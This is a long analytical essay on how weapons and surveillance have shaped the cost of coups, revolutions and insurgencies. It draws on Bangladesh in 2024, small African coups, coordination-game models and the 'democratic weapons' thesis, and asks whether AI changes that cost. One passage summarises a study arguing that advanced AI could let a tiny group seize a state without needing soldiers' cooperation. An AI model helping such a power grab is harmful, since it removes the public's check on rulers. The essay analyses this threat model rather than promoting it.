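# How technology has changed the cost of overthrowing governments by force, and whether AI changes it again

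## The ways governments are overthrown, and what makes overthrow costly

A ruler who governs by force depends on other people to use it. These are the security forces: the army, police, secret police and paramilitaries. They can refuse orders by standing aside, deserting or changing sides, which political scientists call defection. Defection brought down the government of Bangladesh on 5 August 2024.

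Protests had begun in Bangladesh in July, after a court restored a rule reserving 30 per cent of public service jobs for descendants of those who fought in the war of independence. Prime Minister Sheikh Hasina's government responded by having police and paramilitary forces shoot at protesters, then imposed a curfew and deployed 27,000 soldiers. As many as 1,400 people may have died, according to the United Nations human rights office's fact-finding report, *Human Rights Violations and Abuses related to the Protests* (OHCHR, 2025). On 3 August junior officers told the army chief, Waker-uz-Zaman, that they did not want to shoot at protesters. Late the next evening he and other commanders still assured Hasina that they could hold the capital against a march planned for the morning. But that same night he and his generals decided that troops would not fire on civilians, two serving officers told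 Reuters (Paul, Kaushik and Ghoshal, 2024, *Bangladesh army refused to suppress protest, sealing Hasina's fate*).

Hundreds of thousands of people walked towards central Dhaka on 5 August. The police obeyed orders to the end and shot at the crowd in many places, but they could not stop it without the army, and most soldiers and border guards let people pass. Prothom Alo's *How Hasina government planned to thwart 'March to Dhaka' on 5 August* quotes testimony from one official, who estimated that 10,000 to 15,000 people an hour were coming through entry points that the border guards were supposed to control. In the late morning the army chief told Hasina that he could not keep the crowd from her residence, and at about two o'clock a military helicopter flew her out.

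### Four forms of overthrow

The events in Dhaka were a revolution, which here means the overthrow of a government by a mass movement from outside the state, whether violent or not. By the political scientist Mark Beissinger's count, revolutions have been markedly more frequent since the Cold War than during it or in the first half of the twentieth century.

A coup is an illegal attempt by soldiers or other people within the state to remove the ruler by force or the threat of it. In *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, Powell and Thyne (2011) count only overt attempts that target the chief executive, and they call a coup successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. Their definition does not require any deaths. It excludes a revolt by Nepalese police over bad food rations, which was a mutiny because the police rose against their officers and not the prime minister.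 The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, a register kept at the University of Illinois, lists 472 successful coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies between 1945 and early 2026.

Madagascar is a recent example. In October 2025, after more than two weeks of youth-led protests over power and water cuts, an elite army unit called CAPSAT joined the demonstrators and told President Andry Rajoelina to step down (Castanet, *Madagascar's president says a coup is underway after soldiers joined anti-government demonstrations*). The same unit had helped put him in power in 2009. Days later its colonel announced on national radio, "We have taken the power", and said the military was dissolving every institution except the lower house of parliament, which had just voted to impeach the president (TRT World, *Madagascar coup*). Until the last day, events in Madagascar looked much like those in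 Bangladesh, with a large crowd and soldiers unwilling to disperse it. The two cases differ in who took charge afterwards. In Dhaka the army accepted the students' choice of interim leader, while in Madagascar a colonel claimed power for the military. Many cases fall near the line between revolution and coup, and how to classify them is partly a matter of judgement.

An insurgency is a sustained armed campaign against a government by forces outside its army. The FMLN, a coalition of left-wing guerrillas in El Salvador, launched its first major offensive in 1981 and urged government soldiers to defect. Powell and Thyne do not count the offensive as a coup because no part of the government helped it. Older datasets often confused insurgencies with coups, and Powell and Thyne found 153 supposed coups that were really insurgent fighting.

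A self-coup differs from other kinds of overthrow because the ruler stays in office and overthrows the constitution by seizing unlawful power. In Syria in 1962, for example, Khaled el-Azm became premier by a vote of confidence, dissolved parliament, began to rule by decree and then sought powers that the constitution did not give him. Goldsmith (2024), in *Power Grabs from the Top*, verified 147 self-coups between 1950 and 2022. A self-coup needs soldiers to obey the ruler rather than turn against him. Grewal (2024), in *Why Militaries Support Presidential Coups*, therefore sees the danger in an army that obeys a civilian too readily.

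### What "cost" means

The cost of overthrowing a government usually depends most on how many people must take part and how much risk each of them runs. Money is a small part of it. The participants also need weapons and supplies, and they have to act together, a difficulty that is easy to overlook because it doesn't appear in a budget. People who oppose a ruler cannot safely ask one another whether they would join a revolt, and rulers work to keep it that way. In Bangladesh, the government shut down the Internet from 18 to 23 July, during the first wave of killing. OHCHR found that the shutdown stifled the organisation of protests on social media.

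Coups, revolutions and insurgencies differ in how many people and weapons they need and in how much danger each participant faces. Coup plotters can be few, and they use weapons that the state has already paid for, but each risks prison or death. They also need the many people who take no active part not to resist. A revolution may need hundreds of thousands of people but hardly any guns, and the danger to each person falls as the crowd grows. Insurgents have to find arms, food and recruits for years.

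Those are the challenger's costs, but the ruler has a separate one, the cost of staying. The main part is the required force: the number of personnel, or of machines doing their work, that the ruler needs to put down a given challenge. The ruler must also keep those personnel loyal with pay and favours, and watch them. Niger's military rulers, who took power in a coup in 2023, faced this cost in August 2026, when young soldiers mutinied in the capital and fought for about a day around the main airport and the district of the presidential palace. Loyal troops beat them back with Russian help (Asadu, 2026, *Inside the 24-hour mutiny that threatened Niger's ruling junta*). The junta survived, but the loyal part of its army had not been enough to protect it.

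A technology that makes revolution harder can make a coup easier. If a new weapon lets a hundred soldiers scatter a crowd of ten thousand, the ruler is better protected from the crowd but now depends on those hundred soldiers to survive, and they may find it easier than before to stage a coup.

### The claim that rule rests on obedience

People have long argued that rulers are weaker than they look, because their subjects outnumber them and could overpower them whenever they chose. La Boétie made a classic version of this argument in *Discourse on Voluntary Servitude*, which he wrote around 1548 as a young student in France. He observed that a tyrant has only two eyes and two hands, and depends on some of his subjects to spy on the people and beat them. "Resolve to serve no more, and you are at once freed," he wrote, arguing that subjects need only withdraw their support, not attack the tyrant.

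La Boétie thought people go on serving a tyrant partly out of habit, since those born under tyranny take it for the natural state of things, and partly for profit. Five or six men have the tyrant's ear and share in the plunder, six hundred profit under the six, and six thousand under the six hundred, until a very large number of people have something to lose if he falls. La Boétie considered palace guards mostly ceremonial, and remarked that Roman emperors had been killed by their own archers more often than they had been saved by their guards. He also took from the Greek historian Xenophon the observation that bad kings hire foreign soldiers because they dare not arm the people they have wronged. Niger's government has similarly relied on Russian forces.

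Two centuries later, the Scottish philosopher David Hume gave the best-known version of this argument in *Of the First Principles of Government*. He wrote that force is always on the side of the governed, so "the governors have nothing to support them but opinion". By opinion he meant the belief that the government is useful, that it has a right to power, and that property belongs to those who hold it. Hume considered fear and hope of reward secondary. A ruler's own strength doesn't reach far, so people fear him because they expect others to obey him.

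Hume's essay makes two claims. The stronger is that the governed could always win a contest of force, and the weaker is that whoever applies the force must be willing to. A Roman emperor, Hume allowed, might drive his unarmed subjects like cattle, but he had to lead his guardsmen "like men, by their opinion". The stronger claim assumes that people are nearly equal in bodily strength, a premise Hume states outright in *Of the Original Contract* when he explains how government began. That equality may hold among people with bare hands, but it is much less clear that it holds between a crowd and a company with machine guns. The weaker claim holds for any weapon that needs a willing person to use it.

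### Why people who would gain from a revolt may not join one

La Boétie believed that a people needed only to wish for freedom to have it, and said he would not urge them to act if it required any sacrifice. The standard objection is that it requires a large sacrifice from each of them. In *The paradox of revolution* (1971), the economist Gordon Tullock applied Mancur Olson's general theory of groups to revolt. A better government is a public good, because everyone enjoys it, including those who stayed at home while others fought. One more participant barely changes the odds of success, but the ruler can punish participants individually, a point Econlib stresses in its summary of Tullock's work.

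For example, suppose everyone in a city of a million people would gain 100 units of benefit if the ruler fell, and anyone who joined a failed revolt would lose 50.

| | Revolt succeeds | Revolt fails |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 100 | 0 |
| Join | 100 | −50 |

Suppose a revolt has a 30 per cent chance of success without a particular citizen, and her joining would raise that chance by one in a hundred thousand. She gains 100 if the revolt succeeds, whether or not she joins, but loses 50 if she joins and it fails. Staying at home is worth 30 to her on average. Joining is worth about −5, because it barely changes her chance of gaining 100 and adds a 70 per cent chance of losing 50, so she stays at home. If everyone reasons as she does, there is no revolt and each of them gets nothing, although a revolt by the whole city would have succeeded and given each of them 100.

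A colonel might command a brigade that would raise the chance of success from 30 to 70 per cent. Failure means a firing squad, which we can put at −1,000. If he would gain only the public benefit, he too should stay in barracks, since joining is worth −230 to him and staying is worth 30. But if success also brings him a ministry worth 500, joining is worth 120, so he joins. By roughly this reasoning, Tullock came to think that real overthrows are nearly always carried out by insiders who expect a personal reward. Apolte (2015) argues in *Gordon Tullock's Theory of Dictatorship and Revolution* that a dictator therefore has to satisfy the few people close to him who could remove him, and can neglect the public.

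Yet crowds do sometimes rise. One explanation is that people are less selfish than this argument assumes. Tännsjö (2007), in *Social Psychology and the Paradox of Revolution*, rejects the idea that even people who care about the common good would stay at home, and the example supports him. If our citizen counts the gains of all million inhabitants as her own, her tiny effect on the odds is worth about 1,000 to her, far more than the 35 or so she loses by joining.

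Another reply keeps the selfish citizen and looks at what she expects other people to do. Apolte writes a person's expected payoff from open disloyalty as

V = (1 − δπ)G − πCr

where G is the reward for taking part, C the punishment, r the person's own aversion to risk, and π the probability that the government survives. The term δ is 1 if the reward comes only with victory, like the colonel's ministry, and 0 if it comes regardless, like the pride of having been there. The benefit of a better government does not appear, since everyone gets that whether they join or not.

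In the case of pride (δ = 0), suppose G is 40, C is 50, and r is spread evenly through the population from 1 to 2. Let the government's chance of survival equal the share of people who are expected to stay loyal. If people expect 40 per cent to turn against the government, joining is worthwhile for only a third of them. Once they see that only a third joined, just a fifth will join, and after that nobody. But if they start by expecting 50 per cent, 60 per cent join, and then everyone does. The tipping point is an initial expectation of about 45 per cent. Two cities with identical grievances can therefore have opposite outcomes because people's beliefs about their neighbours differed slightly, which is close to what Hume had said about fear.

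I would not rely on the particular numbers. As Apolte himself points out, models of this kind can explain why a crowd suddenly gathers, but not why the ruler leaves, unless the crowd also affects the loyalty of the people around him. In practice, the army has usually been the link between the protest and the ruler's departure, and *Armies and Revolutions* (Barany 2013) treats the army's response as largely deciding whether a revolution succeeds.

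Weapons and surveillance affect nearly everything that makes a government hard to overthrow: how many people a revolt needs, how likely each is to be caught, how easily they can find one another, and how many loyal soldiers a ruler needs to face them. This raises two questions. The first is whether past changes in weapons really made overthrow harder or easier, or only seemed to. The second is whether a ruler with artificial intelligence would still need to lead anyone by their opinion, and if so, whom. La Boétie's tyrant depended on his subjects to be his eyes and arms. Surveillance software might replace the eyes, and autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once activated, might replace the arms.

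## How many people it takes to seize a government and how many to hold it

A takeover needs at least three groups of people, though people who write about AI and coups often treat them as a single number. The first group carries out the seizure itself, by arresting the ruler or occupying ministries. A second, much larger group usually has to acquiesce, neither taking part nor resisting. The third group runs the country once the ruler has gone, and includes clerks, tax collectors and engineers, as well as enough security forces to deal with whoever objects.

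A coup can have enough soldiers to seize a government but too little cooperation from civilians to hold it. In the Kapp Putsch of March 1920, a few thousand right-wing troops marched into Berlin. The regular army would not fight them, and the elected government fled. But workers joined a general strike, senior civil servants refused to take orders from the self-appointed chancellor, Wolfgang Kapp, and he gave up after about four days.

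*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a study for the research organisation Forethought, argues that advanced AI could let a tiny group seize a state because the group would no longer have to win over human soldiers. The study also mentions that a few soldiers have sometimes been enough, citing examples from Erica De Bruin's book *How to Prevent Coups d'État* (2020): 150 soldiers in Gabon, 60 in Dahomey (now Benin) and 10 in Ghana in 1981. These cases may mean that coups never needed much cooperation, and that AI would therefore change less than the study argues, but this depends largely on what happened in each country.

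### Three very small coups

The coup in Gabon took place in February 1964, not in 1963 as Davidson and colleagues write, and it failed despite early success. Junior army and police officers took President Léon Mba from his bed at gunpoint, and by morning they held the airport, the radio station and the government buildings, according to Time's *Gabon, West Germany*. Senior officers stayed at home, and the public hardly reacted.

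Almost everyone in Gabon who could have stopped the rebels acquiesced, but France kept a garrison of 150 in the country. It also had a legal basis to intervene, according to the CIA's *France's African Proteges Growing More Restive*, because a secret agreement allowed Gabon to ask for French help in preserving internal order. President Charles de Gaulle sent several hundred soldiers. Facts on File's *Gabon Coup Reversed* (1964) reports that the coup took place on 17 February, that a five-hour French assault on the rebels' camp on the 19th killed at least 18 Gabonese soldiers, and that Mba returned to office on the 20th.

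Mba was out of office for about three days, too short for the coup to count as successful under Powell and Thyne's seven-day threshold or the ten-day threshold in *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy* (Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz, 2021). Marshall's *Coups d'Etat in Africa, 1946-2004* also lists it as a failure. The 150 rebels were also not a small force relative to Gabon's army. Time put the army at 400 men, so the rebels, some of whom were police, equalled more than a third of its strength. Other accounts put it at 600, which would make them a quarter.

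Dahomey fits the claim much better. On 17 December 1967, 60 paratroopers removed President Christophe Soglo, a general who had taken power in a coup. Maurice Kouandété and Major Mathieu Kérékou led them, according to the University of Central Arkansas' *Dahomey/Benin (1960-present)*. Four days later Lieutenant Colonel Alphonse Alley became head of state, and Soglo never returned to power. Time's *Dahomey* put the army at 800 men in 1963. If it was still about that size, roughly one soldier in thirteen took part. This was the country's fourth coup in seven years, as Time noted that week, so the other soldiers had some reason to expect it to succeed.

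In Ghana, the ten soldiers started the coup but did not carry it out alone. *People power — Mark II — for Ghana*, a January 1982 newspaper report by Meredith and Duodu, counts eight men, all dismissed from the army for bad behaviour. After an army dance at the end of December 1981, they seized three armoured cars and drove around the main camp in Accra calling for support. Hardly anyone joined them until word spread some hours later that Jerry Rawlings, a former air force officer who had led a popular coup in 1979, was behind the plot. The soldiers in the camp then came over and took the airport, the army headquarters and the radio station, and the elected government collapsed without a fight.

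Eight or ten people began the coup in Ghana, but many more helped finish it, and nobody seems to have counted them. According to the CIA's *Ghana* (1982), written about four weeks later, only a small group of enlisted men rallied early and most of the military was apathetic. The CIA also thought that most Ghanaians had little enthusiasm for the new government, while Meredith and Duodu described a crowd of 200,000 celebrating in Accra. Both could be right, since people in the capital may have celebrated while most of the country waited to see what would happen.

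Rawlings then had to find people to govern with, which was harder than seizing power because prominent civilians were reluctant to serve. He also faced economic problems that had not affected the seizure. Ghana had almost run out of foreign exchange, and more than 80 per cent of its petroleum came from Nigeria, which had cut off supplies in 1979 over the executions that followed his first coup.

These cases also come from a list of small coups that supposedly worked, and failed ones attract less attention. By March 1984 Rawlings's own government had put down five organised attempts to overthrow it, according to an official count reported in The Christian Science Monitor's *News In Brief*. A fair test of how often tiny groups succeed would need a list of all their attempts, including those that failed early, and no such list seems to exist.

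The three cases do show that the number of people who act can be very small. When fewer act, more must acquiesce, above all people with weapons. Suppose 60 men in an army of 800 act, and 200 determined loyalists would be enough to defeat them. At most 199 of the other 740 can come out to fight, so at least 541 must stay out of it or join in. The 200 is an invented figure, but whatever the figure, weaker plotters need more of the others to stay out. Davidson and colleagues allow for this, since they say that a few battalions have been enough where they could keep other forces from intervening.

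### How often coups succeed

Albrecht and colleagues compare their own count of coups with five others: Powell and Thyne's, the Cline Center's, De Bruin's, Marshall and Marshall's for the Center for Systemic Peace, and one by the political scientist Naunihal Singh for his book *Seizing Power* (2014). The last column is calculated from their figures.

| Dataset | Years | Attempts | Successes | Success rate |
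|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albrecht and colleagues | 1950–2017 | 477 | 229 | 48% |
| Powell and Thyne | 1950–2017 | 475 | 235 | 49% |
| Marshall and Marshall | 1950–2017 | 530 | 210 | 40% |
| Cline Center (military coups) | 1946–2005 | 511 | 227 | 44% |
| Singh | 1950–2000 | 471 | 238 | 51% |
| De Bruin | 1950–2017 | 409 | 207 | 51% |

The totals are similar even though Albrecht and colleagues dropped 34 events from Powell and Thyne's list and added 37 others. Some of the dropped events were mutinies, some had civilian leaders, and for some they could not identify the plotters.

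Plotters choose when to move, and the datasets leave out plots that never reached an open attempt, so the success rate of about half doesn't give the odds for an officer who is considering a coup. In the model in Capozza's *When Coups Win* (2026), plotters act as soon as their prospects justify the risk of hanging, so the success rate reflects how much risk they will accept and is a poor guide to how strong the government is. That could explain why the rate stays near one half even when attempts become rare. The average also hides large differences between countries. In Powell and Thyne's data, as *Coups and Regimes* tabulates them, nine of Haiti's 13 attempts succeeded and none of Venezuela's 13 did. Attempts are uncommon, with 491 in more than 12,000 country-years since 1950, or about one a year for every 25 countries.

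### Coups as coordination games

Singh's book is mainly about why some coup attempts succeed and others fail. Singh interviewed officers from both sides of Ghana's coups. The historian Danny Orbach recounts in his review, *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (2017), that most of them said their own politics had mattered little. They had backed the side they expected to win, partly to save themselves and partly to protect their soldiers. In game theory, this makes a coup a coordination game, in which each player does best by choosing what most of the others choose. Earlier writers had tended to treat a coup as a battle, which the stronger or more skilful side wins, or as a kind of election, in which officers back the side they agree with.

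A small example shows how cautious such players can be. Suppose that a unit gains 1 if it joins the plotters and they win, loses 3 if it joins them and they lose, and gets 0 if it stays neutral. If it puts the plotters' chance of success at p, then joining is worth

p × 1 − (1 − p) × 3 = 4p − 3

which is above zero only when p is above 75 per cent. A unit that gives the coup a 70 per cent chance expects it to succeed and still stays in barracks.

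Now suppose fighting for the government carries the same stakes, with a gain of 1 if the coup fails and a loss of 3 if it succeeds. The unit will fight for the government only if it puts the coup's chances below 25 per cent. Between 25 and 75 per cent, it does nothing. In the first hours of a coup, when nobody knows much, many units are likely to be in that range, which explains much of why 60 men can be enough. The plotters only need the rest of the army to remain unsure, because while it is unsure, whoever is holding the president has the advantage.

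The 1981 coup in Accra fits this fairly well. Eight dismissed soldiers in armoured cars did not look likely to win, and for some hours the soldiers in the camp neither joined them nor tried hard to stop them. Rawlings's name changed what each soldier expected the others to do. It may also have changed what they wanted, and we can't separate the two effects from this case alone.

The theory also explains some familiar features of coups. They are seldom very bloody, because officers will not sacrifice their men to a lost cause, and a side that begins to look beaten tends to give up. Radio stations matter because a broadcast creates what game theorists call common knowledge: each officer hears the claim of victory and knows the others have heard it too. Singh draws here on Michael Chwe's work, as Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* points out. Little (2017) presents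 a similar formal model, in which officers want to join a coup only if others do, and learn from earlier attempts. Once a government has survived an attempt, everyone knows it is fairly strong, and officers may hold back however unhappy they become. By the same reasoning, a new government in Dahomey, where so many had already fallen, would look weak from the start.

Singh's main statistical evidence is that coups led by higher-ranking soldiers succeed more often. About two-thirds of coups from the top of the army, usually led by generals, succeeded. The rate was about four in ten for coups from the middle, led by majors and colonels, and under a third for those from the bottom, led by anyone from enlisted men to captains. Singh argues that generals do better because they can more easily convince everyone that the matter is already settled. If coups were decided like battles, one might instead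 expect officers from the middle to do best, since they command the actual fighting units.

Albrecht and colleagues reach a similar result when they sort plotters by whether they belonged to the political elite, regardless of rank. Gamal Abdel Nasser was a colonel in both of his coups in Egypt, but they class him as an outsider in 1952 and an insider in 1954, when he sat on the ruling junta. Outsiders led 286 of the 477 coup attempts they studied, but insiders succeeded much more often.

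The evidence on rank could also mean that generals win because they can give orders to more troops. Capozza's finding that the actors with the least firepower succeed most often counts against this, though a general's authority is a form of strength even when no troops move. The failed Soviet coup of August 1991 is better evidence for Singh. The plotters had the high command behind them and far more force than Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president who led the resistance. But Yeltsin's side convinced the army and the public that the plotters were isolated and that troops were leaving them. The plotters became unsure that their own men would obey and called off the attack on the parliament building.

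Critics of Singh mostly accept that coordination matters but ask where officers' expectations come from. Orbach's examples are from before 1950, when Singh's data begin. In February 1936 more than a thousand Japanese soldiers under junior officers occupied large parts of central Tokyo, and some senior generals seemed ready to go along with them. The revolt ended within days after the emperor ordered the army to put it down. A force many times larger than the one that took Dahomey failed because the emperor, a civilian whom both sides regarded as divine, had made clear which side would win. In Germany in July 1944 the plotters against Hitler told other officers that the whole army supported the plot. Nobody believed this once it emerged that Hitler was alive, because everyone assumed that the soldiers would remain devoted to him. In both cases, what officers could credibly expect of one another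 depended on ideology, to which Singh gives little weight.

The failed coup in Turkey in 2016 poses a different problem for the theory. The plotters seized a major television station and announced that they had taken power, but President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan addressed the nation through an aide's phone, and crowds surrounded the tanks. Singh's argument that civilians hardly matter once a coup is under way may have been reasonable when one transmitter served a whole country, but it looks less reliable now.

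In The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, Beth Rabinowitz adds a case from Singh's own material. Ghana's plotters of 1967 spread enough confusion to discourage senior officers from opposing them, but loyal mid-level officers arrested them anyway. De Bruin studied sixteen coup attempts closely and found that the threat of resistance from forces that stood to lose their position under a new ruler mattered more than the difficulty of coordinating, according to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État*. In the example above, such a force would not get 0 by staying neutral, because it might lose everything if the plotters won. It might therefore fight even at poor odds.

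Singh's theory seems to explain well how an undecided army comes to take one side or the other. It is weaker at explaining how many units are undecided to begin with. Both affect how many people must acquiesce, and that number can change within an hour.

### Why a winning coalition is a different number

Discussions of how many supporters a dictator needs often borrow a different kind of figure from selectorate theory. *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), by Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three co-authors, sets out the theory. The selectorate is everyone with at least a nominal say in who rules, and the winning coalition is the part of it whose support the leader needs to stay in power. In a simple presidential democracy, the selectorate is the voters and the winning coalition is about half of them. In a one-party state with sham elections, the selectorate may be nearly every adult, while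 the winning coalition is a few thousand officials and officers.

The theory predicts that a leader with a small coalition will reward its members privately, because that is cheapest. If the coalition numbers in the millions, each private reward would be too small to notice, so the leader does better to spend the money on things everyone enjoys, such as roads or courts.

It also predicts how loyal the coalition will be, which depends on the size of the selectorate as well. Suppose a ruler depends on 1,000 people out of a selectorate of a million, and a challenger who won would choose a new 1,000 more or less at random. Anyone in the present coalition who helped the challenger would have a one in a thousand chance of keeping a place, so the ruler can keep them loyal with fairly modest rewards. If the selectorate were only 2,000, the chance would be one in two, and the ruler would have to offer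 much larger rewards.

The size of a ruler's winning coalition is different from the number of people he needs to control the streets. A riot policeman is part of the required force, but he is hardly part of the coalition if the ruler can easily replace him. A banker who finances the ruling party may be in the coalition without being part of the force, and the head of the army belongs to both. A dictator who answers to a thousand people may still need a hundred thousand to put down a revolt. La Boétie's tyrant also answered to a few people but needed many more to keep control.

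### How many it takes to hold a country

The best-known estimate of the required force comes from *Force Requirements in Stability Operations* (1995), by James Quinlivan of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. The paper compared the size of the forces used in past efforts to keep or restore order with the population they had to control, rather than with the number of armed opponents. Ordinary policing of a peaceful population took between one and four officers per 1,000 inhabitants. The long, difficult British campaigns in Malaya and Northern Ireland took about 20 per 1,000, counting both police and soldiers. Twenty per 1,000 became a rule of thumb, and the United States Army's 2006 counterinsurgency manual repeated it as a common minimum, with a warning that any fixed ratio depends heavily on the situation.

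Later work supports that warning. In *Manpower and Counterinsurgency* (2011), Jeffrey Friedman examined 171 campaigns since the First World War. Governments did somewhat better when they had more troops per inhabitant in the area of fighting, but Friedman found no support for a threshold at 20 per 1,000 or at any other level. This is not very surprising, since populations differ in hostility, troops differ in skill and brutality, and cities are harder or easier to control than mountains for different reasons. Quinlivan's cases also mostly concern efforts to restore order with outside help, so they may not apply to a ruler facing his own people.

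Most governments keep far fewer than 20 soldiers and police per 1,000 people. At that ratio, Dahomey, with about 2.3 million people in 1967, would have needed 46,000, but its army had perhaps 800 men. Bangladesh, with around 170 million people in 2024, would have needed 3.4 million, but its government added only 27,000 soldiers to the police and paramilitaries. Rulers can manage with so few because they don't expect everyone to rise at once. Like seizing power, holding it therefore depends on acquiescence, but from the population as well as the army.

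Despite those reservations, the rule can illustrate how many refusals a ruler can survive. If a nationwide revolt in a country of 10 million people would require 20 security personnel per 1,000 inhabitants, the ruler would need 200,000 in all. A ruler who has 300,000 can survive the refusal of 100,000, or one third. In general, if a ruler has F personnel and needs R, the share that can refuse is 1 − R/F.

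That share depends heavily on the ratio, which is the least certain part of the calculation. If 10 per 1,000 were enough, the ruler would survive even if two-thirds of the 300,000 refused. If the revolt required 30 per 1,000, the ruler would need all 300,000. If machines did half the work of the 200,000, only 100,000 people would have to obey.

The one-third limit assumes that people who refuse go home. If they change sides instead, and each ties down one loyal soldier, each defection deprives the ruler of two people and the limit falls to one sixth. With 50,000 defectors, 250,000 personnel remain loyal, but 50,000 of them are busy with their former colleagues, which leaves exactly the 200,000 needed to deal with the revolt.

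Keeping 300,000 people under arms in a country of 10 million would take about one working-age man in ten, which few rulers could sustain for long. A more ordinary force of 60,000 could supply 20 per 1,000 residents for only 3 million people. It could deal with a revolt in the capital, or in one or two provinces, as long as the other 7 million people stayed quiet. This is one reason rulers try so hard to stop unrest from spreading.

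Even the force of 300,000 might not protect a ruler against a coup, because a few hundred soldiers close to the ruler could succeed if the rest waited to see who was winning. In a revolt, the margin of one third would cover scattered refusals by soldiers who decide separately, but soldiers facing a crowd watch one another, much as Singh's officers did. Once they start to believe that more than a third will refuse, those who would have obeyed must consider what will happen to them if they are still shooting when the government falls.

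## The theory that cheap weapons favour rebels and costly weapons favour rulers

The force required depends partly on what soldiers carry. A company with machine guns can stop a crowd that would overwhelm the same company with swords. Several writers have built a general theory of politics on this observation. They argue that the dominant weapon of an age, the one that decides battles, determines how many fighters a state needs, and that the people it needs as fighters can bargain with it or rebel against it. They conclude that weapons that are cheap and easy to use spread power widely, while costly or difficult ones concentrate it.

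The idea dates back at least to the fifth century BC, when an anonymous Athenian, whom scholars call Pseudo-Xenophon, wrote that it was fair for the city's poor to have a say in government because they rowed its warships. Modern writers agree more on the conclusion than on the mechanism. Some look at a weapon's price, some at the skill it requires, and some at the number of people needed to use it.

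### What makes a weapon democratic

In *You and the Atom Bomb*, an essay for the magazine Tribune in October 1945, George Orwell complained that hardly anyone was asking how difficult the new bomb was to make. He suggested that, with some exceptions, ages tend to be despotic when the dominant weapon is expensive or hard to make, and that "the common people have a chance" when it is cheap and simple. He classed tanks, battleships and bombers as tyrannical weapons, and muskets, rifles, longbows and hand-grenades as democratic ones.

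Orwell thought that whether a weapon helped rebels or rulers depended on who could produce it. He believed the flintlock musket had made the American and French revolutions possible because craftsmen almost anywhere could make one. The breech-loading rifle was more complicated, but scores of countries made it and it was easy to smuggle, so Boers, Bulgars and Moroccans could fight for their independence. He thought every later advance in weapons had helped the state. He expected the atomic bomb to complete this shift, leaving two or three super-states that could not conquer one another and whose subjects could not revolt.

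That forecast held up badly. Over the next thirty years most European colonies became independent, and in 1991 one of the super-states, the Soviet Union, fell apart. The Los Angeles Times' *Orwell's 5 greatest essays* (2013) points out that Orwell did not consider that possibility. The Soviet Union's tens of thousands of nuclear warheads were no help. Nuclear weapons dominate war between states but may matter very little inside one, because a ruler can hardly use them on his own capital.

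Stanislav Andreski, a Polish-born sociologist, focused on how many people take part in war rather than on what weapons cost. His *Military Organization and Society* (1954) introduced the military participation ratio, the share of a population that a society uses in war. He argued that societies tend to become more equal as this ratio rises, because military organisation determines who can use violence, and other kinds of power ultimately rest on that ability. But he also considered how easily armed men can suppress unarmed ones. According to *Stanislav Andreski* (2005), a summary of his work on the History News Network, he expected future armies to combine broad mobilisation with strict subordination, and thought this would increase inequality.

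The historian Carroll Quigley's posthumous *Introduction to Weapons Systems and Political Stability* (1983) calls a weapon cheap if an ordinary man could buy it with a year's savings or less, and easy to use if he could master it in weeks or months. Weapons that meet both tests are "amateur" weapons, and those that are expensive and difficult to use are "specialist" ones. Quigley's best weapons of around 1100 were the armoured knight and the castle. Fewer than one man in a hundred could afford them, and it took more than a hundred peasants to support each knight. His best weapons of around 1880 were the Winchester rifle and the Colt revolver, which cost an American not much more than a hundred dollars. He was wrong to say that no government could then get anything better, because Prussia had used steel breech-loading artillery, which no farmer could buy, against France ten years earlier.

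These criteria often agree, which makes it hard to tell which of them matters. They come apart for a few weapons.

| Weapon | Cheap to make? | Quick to learn? | Needs many people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armoured knight | No | No | No |
| English longbow | Yes | No | Yes |
| Athenian warship | No | No | Yes |
| Rifle, about 1880 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Orwell lists the longbow as a democratic weapon, but a good archer needed years of practice, so it fails one of Quigley's tests. English kings required villagers to practise. Rebels marched on London in 1381, many of them carrying bows, but the crown put the revolt down.

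The economics writer Noah Smith gave the theory its most popular recent form. Smith (2013), in *Drones will cause an upheaval of society like we haven’t seen in 700 years*, argued that the gun let a farmer with two weeks' training shoot a nobleman who had trained all his life, so success in war came to depend on motivating large numbers of people rather than on keeping a few warriors loyal. He called the centuries since then the "Age of the Gun", and warned that robot armies might end it. He acknowledged that Stalin and Mao also came to power in that age, but replied that they "still had to win hearts and minds", and that their regimes softened once people stopped believing in them. On that account, the need for popular support is a weak limit on rulers, since it took decades to restrain Stalin's successors.

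*Democracy Dies With The Rifleman*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, treats weapons as one of three standard explanations for the rise of democracy. Another is that people pay more tax to a state they regard as their own. The third is that democracies avoid civil wars, because a movement strong enough to win one could usually win an election instead. The post also argues that great powers now need so many expensive weapons that only governments with broad popular support can afford to compete. If that is right, costly weapons have recently favoured popular government, the reverse of Orwell's rule. It warns that automation may let states produce weapons without that support. Kingston (2025), writing for the magazine UnHerd, similarly argues that conscription created mass politics and that automated war will end it.

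### Guns spread centuries before votes

A commenter on the LessWrong post objected that infantry with bows, pikes and guns had clearly overtaken mounted knights by about 1500, and asked, "so then where was the democracy?" All men gained a lasting right to vote only in 1848 in France and in 1918 in Britain.

Quigley answered that guns remained expensive and awkward for more than four hundred years, so the age of amateur weapons began only around 1780. That resolves the difficulty only by letting politics lag behind weapons by whatever interval is needed, and almost any sequence of events would fit a theory that flexible. In his own table of weapons and governments, authoritarian rule follows specialist weapons by 500 years in the Bronze Age and by 17 years in the twentieth century. Democracy follows amateur weapons by 100 years in Greece and by 50 in modern Europe.

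The last period in Quigley's table is easier to test, and the table is wrong about it. Quigley dates an authoritarian age from 1934 to the present and attributes it to tanks, aircraft and missiles replacing the rifle. But by 2000 most states held competitive elections, even though advanced weapons had become more expensive and harder to use throughout the period.

Gunpowder mainly strengthened kings in the centuries between the first guns and the first mass electorates. It made siege artillery possible, which Quigley says had made private castles obsolete by 1580. Nobles could no longer take refuge in them, so the advantage went to whoever could pay for cannon.

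Smith himself later gave a similar account in *The future of war is the future of society* (2025). He noted that armies had widely adopted firearms by the 1400s but grew from tens of thousands of men to hundreds of thousands only in the 1600s, because rulers first had to learn to tax and borrow on a much larger scale. He drew on the historian Paul Kennedy, who found that the winners of gunpowder wars tended to be the best tax collectors, and on the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that paying for these wars created the modern bureaucratic state.

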